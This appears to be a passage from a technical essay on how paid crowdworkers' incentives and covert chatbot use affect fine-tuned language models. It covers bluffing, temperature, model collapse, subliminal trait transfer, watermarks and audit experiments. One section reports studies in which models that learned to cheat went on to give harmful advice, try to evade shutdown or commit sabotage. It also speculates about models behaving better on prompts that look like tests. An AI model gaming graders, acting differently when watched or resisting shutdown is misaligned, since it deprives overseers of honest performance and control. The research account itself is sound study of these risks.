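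### How sampling settings exaggerate a habit

A model that has perfectly copied the mixture in its data can still behave differently in use. Developers often sample at a temperature $T$ below 1, which favours the likelier tokens. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, the probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose 70% of the answers to a kind of prompt bluff and 30% admit ignorance, and that the first token settles which kind of answer follows. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that has learned these proportions squares both probabilities, so it bluffs with probability $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$, or about 84%. If it always takes the likeliest token, it bluffs every time. If only 30% of the answers bluffed, the model would bluff about 16% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and never if it always took the likeliest token.

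The assumption about the first token matters a lot. If the 70% of bluffs begin in ten different ways, each with a probability of 7%, while every admission begins with "I", then a model that always takes the likeliest token will always admit ignorance. At a temperature of 0.5, it will bluff only about 35% of the time. Low temperatures exaggerate the most common opening, which favours templates. A phrase that one prolific writer always uses can become more likely than the openings of a larger number of answers from people who each start differently.

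Requesters should test for bad habits both at a temperature of 1 and at the settings they will use in the product. If they test only by always choosing the most likely token, a habit that appears in 20% of answers could seem to have disappeared, and one that appears in 60% could seem universal.

### Does the model learn the worker's incentives?

Fine-tuning copies what the workers wrote into the model, but not their incentives. A worker who bluffs because nobody checks will probably stop when someone starts checking. A model trained on that worker's answers isn't paid, so it will go on bluffing at roughly the same rate however often people check. Two pay schemes that lead to the same answers will produce the same model, even if one set of writers cared about the truth and the other only about the money.

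Checking can affect what the model learns if workers recognise the planted test items and take care only over those. The dataset will then contain careful answers to prompts that look like tests and careless answers to the rest, and the model can learn that difference. It would then do well on a requester's evaluation that used similar prompts, and worse with real users. I don't know of any study of this, but it follows from how the training objective works.

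A model trained on these demonstrations may learn a general rule, such as "write what a hurried reviewer will accept". Every answer in the dataset passed review, and a confident tone, generous length, tidy structure and plausible sources all helped. That one rule would explain all four traits. The pre-training data also includes plenty of text about people who write to please an examiner, so the model could draw on that idea. If it did learn the rule, it could find ways to please reviewers that no worker had used.

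Some experiments suggest that models that learn to cheat on some tasks can misbehave more broadly. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, fine-tuned models on demonstrations of harmless cheating, in which answers exploited how simple tasks would be graded. The models went on to cheat in new ways on other tasks, and some also gave harmful advice or tried to evade shutdown. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and say it needs confirming on more realistic tasks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related result in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning also engaged in sabotage and cooperated with malicious goals.

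Unlike ordinary demonstrations, those in that first experiment were meant to show cheating. In a commercial dataset most accepted answers are probably decent, so "answer the question well" explains nearly as much of the data as "please the reviewer". The reviewer never appears in the text, and a model can reduce its loss by copying tone, length and structure separately, without learning why writers chose them. I think the strong version is unlikely for a dataset where writers cut corners in a minority of answers, and more likely for one where they do so in nearly all of them.

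Some researchers also argue more generally that imitation is safer than reward, because an imitator has no reason to do things its demonstrators wouldn't. Cohen and Hutter, of UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind, defend a version of this for much more powerful systems. They argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and that scenarios in which part of an imitator takes over for its own ends are implausible. These risks are far more extreme than a chatbot that tries to please reviewers, so a reader can accept their conclusion and still worry about the smaller problem.

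The context of the training examples seems to affect how far cheating spreads. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning also behaved worse on unrelated tests. The effect was smaller when the training prompts presented the cheating as permitted (inoculation prompting). Training the models beforehand on documents meant to give them a suitable belief about cheating didn't help. A method like inoculation prompting might also work for demonstrations. If writers were told to guess when unsure, the requester could include that instruction in the training prompt, so that the model associates guessing with the instruction. Nobody seems to have tried this with paid writers.

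### What later reinforcement learning changes

Schulman's remedy combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning. The demonstrations should include answers that express uncertainty, question a false premise or admit a mistake, so that the model learns how to do these things. Reinforcement learning then teaches it when to do them, because the score depends on whether its own answers are right.

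Whether this works depends on the scoring. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an admission of ignorance earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right gains on average by answering when $p - k(1-p) > 0$, which gives

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an admission of not knowing earns zero, and an error loses $k$ points. With $k = 3$, answering raises the expected score only above 75% confidence. With $k = 0$, an admission scores no better than an error, so guessing is always the better strategy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about theoretical work with researchers at OpenAI, Vempala argues that ordinary post-training encourages hallucination in this way.

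Human ratings can be worse than a badly chosen $k$. Schulman said that raters reward "what's convincing, what sounds right", and they often lack the information to check a claim. The crowdworkers in the Hosking study missed most of the errors in confident answers, so a reward model trained on such ratings would favour bluffing learned from the demonstrations. The survey on reward hacking also cites an experiment, ODIN, which found that a model can keep lengthening its answers to gain reward unless the reward model separates length from quality. Because reinforcement learning explores, a model can also find ways to please raters that no writer used.

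Goldberg also notes that reinforcement learning can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it. Fine-tuning has to make the model admit ignorance at least occasionally, so some writers must have done so in their demonstrations and reviewers must have accepted those answers. If reviewers rejected all of them, reinforcement learning is harder, even with perfect scoring.

OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, gives a rough idea of what the later stages do. Becker and colleagues ran their factual tests on the 7-billion-parameter version. After fine-tuning, it refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. Its developers then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and after that used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The resulting model refused 229 biographies,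 and 51.8% of its claims were supported. It guessed much less, making slightly more correct claims than before and fewer than half as many unsupported ones. On the other 500 subjects, though, it guessed almost as much as before, and the supported share rose only from 77.9% to 78.5%.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same base model only on OpenAssistant answers with the unknown claims removed. It reached 82.7% on the other subjects, better than OLMo 3 at any stage, and 47.3% on biographies, slightly worse than the final version of OLMo 3. They didn't test whether combining the two approaches would do better.

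### Testing two pay schemes directly

Researchers could directly measure how pay or review affects a model by collecting two datasets that differ only in the pay or review scheme, fine-tuning the same base model on each and comparing the results. No published study seems to have done this with pay alone. The closest studies changed how people wrote the data.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions either normally or while trying to make a model give a wrong answer. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests and worse on a varied set of questions from other fields, so the conditions under which people write can measurably change the model. *Models in the Loop* (2021), which involved 1,931 MTurk workers, compared question-answering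 models trained on data from different collection methods. Workers in the adversarial conditions earned a bonus for each valid question that fooled the model, but their task was also different, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of the bonus alone.

A version for demonstrations could have 80 writers each answer the same 100 prompts under the same instructions. After accepting the job, half would learn that they will be paid per accepted answer, and half that they will be paid by the hour at a rate that gives similar earnings. Telling them after they accept prevents the two schemes from attracting different people. At $1 per answer, as in the earlier examples, the 8,000 answers would cost about $8,000, plus review.

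Each group of 40 can be split into four teams of ten, with a separate model trained on each team's 1,000 answers. With only one model per scheme, a single unusual writer could account for the difference. The tests should include questions with no true answer, which reveal bluffing, and should measure answer length, repeated openings and whether cited sources exist and support the claim. The requester should also measure how many claims in each dataset the base model could already state correctly. If the hourly writers did more research, their answers may contain more facts that are new to the model, and the resulting model could bluff more even though its data were more honest.

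The same eight models can show whether any of them has learned to write for a reviewer. Half of the test prompts would mention that a specialist will check every fact, and the other half that nobody will. Most models may be a little more careful with the first version, so the test should compare how much models change under the two schemes. If models trained on piece-rate answers change much more than the others, they have probably learned something about being checked. If both groups change equally, the writers' habits are the simpler explanation.

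## What a model learns from AI-written demonstrations

AI-written answers can each be better than human ones and still make a dataset less varied. In the July 2023 experiment on Prolific, the summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the rest. Veselovsky and colleagues also measured how similar summaries of the same abstract were, using the longest sequence of words that both summaries in a pair contained in the same order. The average similarity was 45.6% for summaries labelled AI-written and 27.1% for those labelled human.

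Part of that gap may come from how the researchers sorted the summaries, because a classifier trained on ChatGPT's output picks out the text that most resembles it. Most workers who used a chatbot in 2023 probably used the same one, which may also have contributed. Workers can now choose among several, but Xu and Malkin still found in 2025 that suspected chatbot answers were more alike than other answers.

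The average similarity over the whole dataset will hardly show this loss of variety. If 10% of the answers are AI-written, only 1% of pairs consist of two AI-written answers. If mixed pairs are no more alike than human pairs, the average similarity score rises only from 27.1% to 27.3%.

Low sampling temperatures can make the effect on the trained model much larger. Suppose 12% of the answers are AI-written and half of those begin with the same word, while all the remaining answers are spread evenly over 47 other first words. That word then begins 6% of the answers in the dataset, and each of the others begins 2%. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly would begin 16% of its answers with that word at a temperature of 0.5, and all of them if it always picks the likeliest token.

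### Style without ability

In 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning smaller models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They gathered up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output from conversations people had posted online, a public corpus and Discord bots. Mechanical Turk workers judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

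However, training on more of this data did not improve the models' scores on any of the benchmarks with known answers, which covered knowledge, coding and problem solving. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the models scored lower than before fine-tuning, while ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | Score, 7-billion model | Score, 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
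| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The models learned mostly style from the varied conversations. Before fine-tuning, the LLaMA model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. This rose to 50% after 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million, which is about how often two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt agree with each other. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose faster, from 57% to 99% after 20 million tokens. That is already about three times the size of the whole InstructGPT demonstration set, so these figures don't show how quickly a small dataset would pass on a chatbot's tone.

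The experiment also had no comparison group trained on human conversations. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that chatty training data is a poor match for a test that requires short answers. If so, human-written chat could have lowered the scores too. Their whole dataset came from ChatGPT, while a requester whose workers secretly use AI gets a mixture of human and AI text. The base models were also far weaker than ChatGPT, so its answers contained many facts they hadn't learned, a problem that an honest expert's answers can also cause.

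The crowd ratings are still a practical warning for requesters. If chatbot answers teach a model to sound confident without making it more accurate, people who compare its answers by eye may report an improvement. Some of the inherited style may be welcome, since the imitation models also produced less toxic text than their base models, but a requester who hired people to avoid a chatbot's style would not want it.

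### Models that name the wrong maker

A model that claims another company built it is a more obvious sign of borrowed text. Users of Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, reported that it seemed to say OpenAI had developed it and gave them a link to OpenAI's developer pages. iFlytek denied having copied ChatGPT and blamed training data that other developers also use. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found that seven misstated their identity.

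*Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models still claimed a developer other than their own. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. The paper suggests that text from these companies dominates the data that others use for fine-tuning. *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to elicit such errors, also found that most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

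Li and colleagues instead attributed the mistaken identities to hallucination, after finding that the models that misidentified themselves wrote quite differently from the models they claimed to be. This is good evidence that they aren't renamed copies of those models. It doesn't rule out that some of the fine-tuning data came from another company's chatbot, because a model trained on a small share of such text would still write in its own way.

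A model may also learn a wrong name in pre-training, since the web contains many conversations with chatbots that introduce themselves. Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when people asked in Chinese, which seems easier to explain by Chinese web text than by deliberate copying. GPT-4 has also called itself GPT-3. A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of who wrote the demonstrations, unless the same base model gets its name right when trained without the suspect answers.

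### Model collapse and a single round of training

"Model collapse" is the best-known warning about AI-written training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used the term for what happens when each generation of models learns from text the previous one wrote. They fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on real text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for nine generations.

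The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. Fine-tuning on real text lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text then raised it by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the real data in every generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

Rare content disappears first. If one answer in 2,000 has some unusual feature, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 61% chance of containing none, and a model trained only on that sample would see no example of it. The risk is the same whether people or a model wrote the answers. AI-written data does extra harm when the process repeats, because each generation of models learns from a sample of the previous generation's output and can't recover what an earlier sample missed.

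We can work out how fast this happens for an ideal imitator. If each generation learns from $M$ answers, the chance that two randomly chosen answers are of different kinds shrinks on average by a factor of

$$1 - \frac{1}{M}$$

per generation. With 1,000 answers, one round costs 0.1% of the variety and nine rounds cost less than 1%. Random sampling therefore can't do much harm in one round of fine-tuning. One round reduces variety noticeably only if the chatbot's answers are already narrower than people's, as they seem to have been in the summary experiment. Shumailov and colleagues also generated their text with beam search, which looks for the likeliest continuations and probably removed variety faster than random sampling would.

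Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers rarely throw away their old data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Predictions of held-out stories got worse with every generation when each model's output replaced the existing data, but stayed as good or improved when the researchers added the output to that data. In a similar test with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

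The experiment suggests that keeping the original dataset stops later models from drifting away from it, whoever wrote the data. The result is often summarised as showing that human data prevents collapse, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment used no human data.

The same paper has a proof for simple linear models. Let $E_1$ be the error of the model trained on the original data. Then the $n$th model's error is

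$$E_{\text{replace}} = nE_1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} \le E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < 1.65\,E_1$$

The case $n = 2$ is the closest to a single delivery, because the second model is the first to learn from another model's output. Its error is $2E_1$ if the generated data replaces the original, and at most $1.25E_1$ if the dataset is half original and half generated. Mixing limits the increase in error, but a requester who pays for twice as much human data expects the error to fall to about $0.5E_1$, so the mixed dataset could leave up to 2.5 times the expected error.

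This comparison makes covert chatbot use look worse than it probably is. In the proof, the generated half comes from a model trained only on the original half, so it can't add new information. A worker's chatbot was trained on far more text than the requester's dataset contains, and its answers may well be informative.

Researchers still disagree about whether mixing human and synthetic data is enough to prevent model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof that avoiding it requires certain mathematical conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

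Some of the disagreement about model collapse is over its definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has collapsed only if its error keeps growing, so a model could be permanently worse without having collapsed. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. This comparison is more useful to someone who has paid for human answers, and it makes sense after a single round of training.

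Gerstgrasser and colleagues provide a little direct evidence about single rounds too. They trained models on the shapes of drug molecules and found that, when generated data replaced the original, most of the damage came in the first round. But they replaced all the original data, whereas people will normally have written most of the demonstrations in a delivery. A repeated loop is possible if contractors use a company's current chatbot to write demonstrations for its successor. In most other cases, the risk is better described as a narrower range of answers than as collapse.

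### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Text can also pass on a trait that it never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student starts as the same model without the instruction, but after fine-tuning it often prefers cats.

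How strongly a model picks up its teacher's traits depends on the training method. Developers often fine-tune with a low-rank adapter, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. With a rank-1 adapter, which can make only one independent change to each weight matrix, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. When they trained all the weights instead, it did so 3% of the time.

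Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a fragile by-product of adapters (LoRA is the usual kind). It peaked at middle adapter ranks, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student model named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

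Feng and colleagues dispute the peak. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose. Transfer also grew stronger with more distinct examples, and full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of them than a very small adapter did. Developers who use small adapters to limit what a model picks up from a dataset could therefore increase transfer.

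Cloud and colleagues thought that number lists passed a trait from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) helps explain why. A trait corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's internal activations, and a model pushed in that direction predicts the number lists more easily. The directions carried over between two versions of OLMo 3, but not between different model families.

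The condition now looks like a strong tendency rather than a rule. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer between different small models, and Feng and colleagues also saw weak transfer between base models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and others showing that transfer between models can occur when the prompts cover many subjects.

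Draganov's experiments are closer to paid demonstrations because the teacher model answers ordinary instructions. The researchers gave the teacher a preference, such as admiration for the United Kingdom, and removed every answer that a filter or a language model linked to it. Models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. Other researchers later found subtle hints in these answers that people can often spot, which may be why models unrelated to the teacher also pick up the preference.

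Skills can pass between models in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that was trained to count letters in words and then answered ordinary instructions. A student with the same base model learned from those answers and became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control, although direct training could raise its score to 80.9%. So Gudibande's finding that imitation passes on style but little ability may not hold when the two models are closely related.

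Most workers who covertly use a chatbot probably use one unrelated to the requester's model, so this risk is usually small. The exceptions are contractors who use a company's own chatbot to write data for that company, as some people on OpenAI projects may have done, and requesters who fine-tune an open model that their workers also use. If such a requester commissions human answers to rid a model of some habit, AI-written answers could bring the habit back even if they contain no reference to it. This is an inference. In the experiments by Feng's and Nief's teams, the training sets had at least 10,000 examples, all from a teacher with a strong planted preference. A few hundred pasted answers from an ordinary chatbot should have a much weaker effect.

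Reading the dataset would not reveal the problem. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that training on such data pushes a model's weights in a direction that correlates with the one that gave the teacher its trait. They think this could help auditors, but it is most useful to someone who already has a trait in mind.

### Traces of a watermark

Some AI companies can watermark their models' text, and the watermark can survive in a model trained on that text. One common method uses a secret key to choose a different "green" list of words at each point in a text, and makes the model slightly more likely to pick words from that list. Anyone with the key can then check for the watermark by counting the green words. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) studied whether a second model trained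 on watermarked text would learn the same preference.

Researchers had Llama 2 write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a watermark that favored words from "green lists," each holding a quarter of the vocabulary. They mixed these pairs in different proportions with unmarked ones and fine-tuned a Llama 1 model on each mixture. They then fed each model more watermarked text and checked how often it predicted green words. When 5% of the training data was watermarked, the chance of an unaffected model predicting so many green words was below one in 100,000. Because the researchers scored 225,000 tokens, a result that strong needs only about 25.4% green words, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

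That test requires access to the model's predicted probabilities. Someone who can only read the model's answers needs about 10% of the training data to be watermarked and has to ask roughly 10,000 questions. A company that has kept the exact text it sold can detect watermarked text that makes up as little as 1% of the data. The traces were much weaker when the model wrote in a different language from the watermarked text. A second round of fine-tuning on human-written OpenAssistant answers weakened the evidence considerably but didn't remove it.

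The watermark had little effect on the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks, so a requester wouldn't notice it by testing quality. Only someone with the key can test for it, usually the chatbot's developer. Sander and colleagues mention crowdworkers who use ChatGPT as one way such text can get into training data by accident. A requester who believes people wrote every answer could therefore face strong evidence from a competitor that its chatbot wrote some of them, possibly in breach of its terms.

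### Deliberate and covert use of chatbot text

Laboratories deliberately train on model-written answers, and in Lambert's judgement this works well enough that such answers now make up most fine-tuning data. Gudibande also found that 6,000 ChatGPT answers of the right kind raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27. AI-written text is therefore not bad training data in itself, so a requester could reasonably ask why it matters if workers supply some of it without saying so.

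A developer who uses synthetic data openly checks it. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 70% of prompts of some hard kind. If automated checks reject nine in ten wrong answers, about 96% of the accepted answers are right. If a reviewer reads for general impression and catches only one wrong answer in ten, about 72% are right. The developer can also ask for several answers to each prompt and keep the best, while a worker in a hurry is likely to paste the first.

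The developer also knows which model wrote the text, so they can choose one whose terms allow the use and whose base model is unrelated to the student, and replace it if its answers turn out to share a flaw. When workers use chatbots covertly, the requester may have text from several chatbots and many different prompts, with no record of either.

Covert use also costs the requester far more than generating the text directly. ChatGPT graded the picture descriptions in the captioning experiment for about 0.3 cents each, and a short written answer should also cost very little to generate. A requester who pays a worker $1 for a pasted answer is paying for human work that wasn't done. A person writing the answer might have supplied something the model lacked, which is usually the reason for hiring people.

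The most serious difference is that the requester believes the answers are an independent human check. Suppose three workers answer each question and the requester accepts any answer that two of them give. If 12% of the answers are AI-written, at least two of the three answers come from a chatbot for 4% of questions. At 40%, this happens for 35% of questions. If the workers use the same chatbot, its mistakes can look like human agreement. If chatbots also wrote some of the "human" reference answers used to score a model, and they tend to make the same mistakes as the model, the model will look more accurate than it is.

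For a dataset of everyday prompts with easily checked answers, these differences may mean little more than that the requester overpaid. They matter most when the requester wants a dialect, a personal voice, expert judgement or corrections of errors that chatbots share.

### Training with and without the flagged answers

A requester can measure how the AI-written answers in a particular delivery affect a particular model by training it on the delivery with and without the answers an audit flagged. Published experiments can't establish this effect. The comparison should use the base model, adapter settings and number of passes planned for the product, because hidden transfer in particular depends on them.

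1. Train the three models suggested for the audit: one on the whole delivery, one without the flagged answers, and one with as many answers removed at random. Match the random removals by kind of prompt, because flagged answers may cluster on hard prompts, and losing those would change the model whoever wrote them.
2. If the budget allows, train a fourth in which people working under observation have rewritten the flagged answers. This keeps both the prompts and the size of the dataset the same.
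3. Train a fifth in which a chatbot has deliberately written half of the answers. Sander's team mixed their data in fixed proportions from 0% to 100% for a similar purpose, and a large dose shows which measurements respond to AI-written text at all.
4. Repeat each training run with at least three random seeds, to see how much the results vary by chance.

The requester can measure variety by giving every model the same few hundred prompts, ten times each at a temperature of 1 and again at the product's settings. It can then score how similar each model's answers to the same prompt are, as Veselovsky's team did for summaries. Counting repeated openings and lists would help show where any similarity comes from.

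A requester needs questions with known answers to measure error rates, because crowd ratings rose in Gudibande's experiment while accuracy fell. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 20% to 23%, the requester needs about 2,900 questions per model, or fewer when giving every model the same questions and comparing the answers question by question.

To test how a model identifies itself, the requester should remove any system prompt that tells the model its name, then ask who made it, how it is related to companies such as OpenAI, and where to find its developer pages. Gemini-Pro's mistake appeared in Chinese, so it helps to ask in several languages. A model that gives the wrong name 3% of the time has a 54% chance of getting through 20 attempts without a mistake, but only a 5% chance of getting through 100.

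Hidden preferences are harder to test because nobody knows which ones to look for. A requester who fears that an old habit has returned can ask the model about it directly and also check whether it appears in responses to everyday requests, such as one for a short story. Feng and colleagues recommend both, since many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal elsewhere. Nief's results are a reason to test with both the system prompt used in training and the one users will get.

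If the model trained without the flagged answers differs from the other two, and random removal made no difference, the flagged answers are probably responsible. But some of them may be human-written. If the detector wrongly flags plain or second-language writing, removing the flagged answers also removes that style, which will change the model too. The model trained with half its answers from a chatbot helps to separate the two explanations. If AI-written text caused the difference, this model should differ from the one trained without flagged answers in the same way as the other two do, but by more.

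Finding no difference is harder to interpret. In the audit example, dropping the flagged answers only lowers the AI-written share from 12% to about 2%, which may have too small an effect to see. If the half-chatbot model also performs like the rest, the requester has little reason to discard the flagged answers for this model. The requester should still keep them out of any test set meant to show how people answer.
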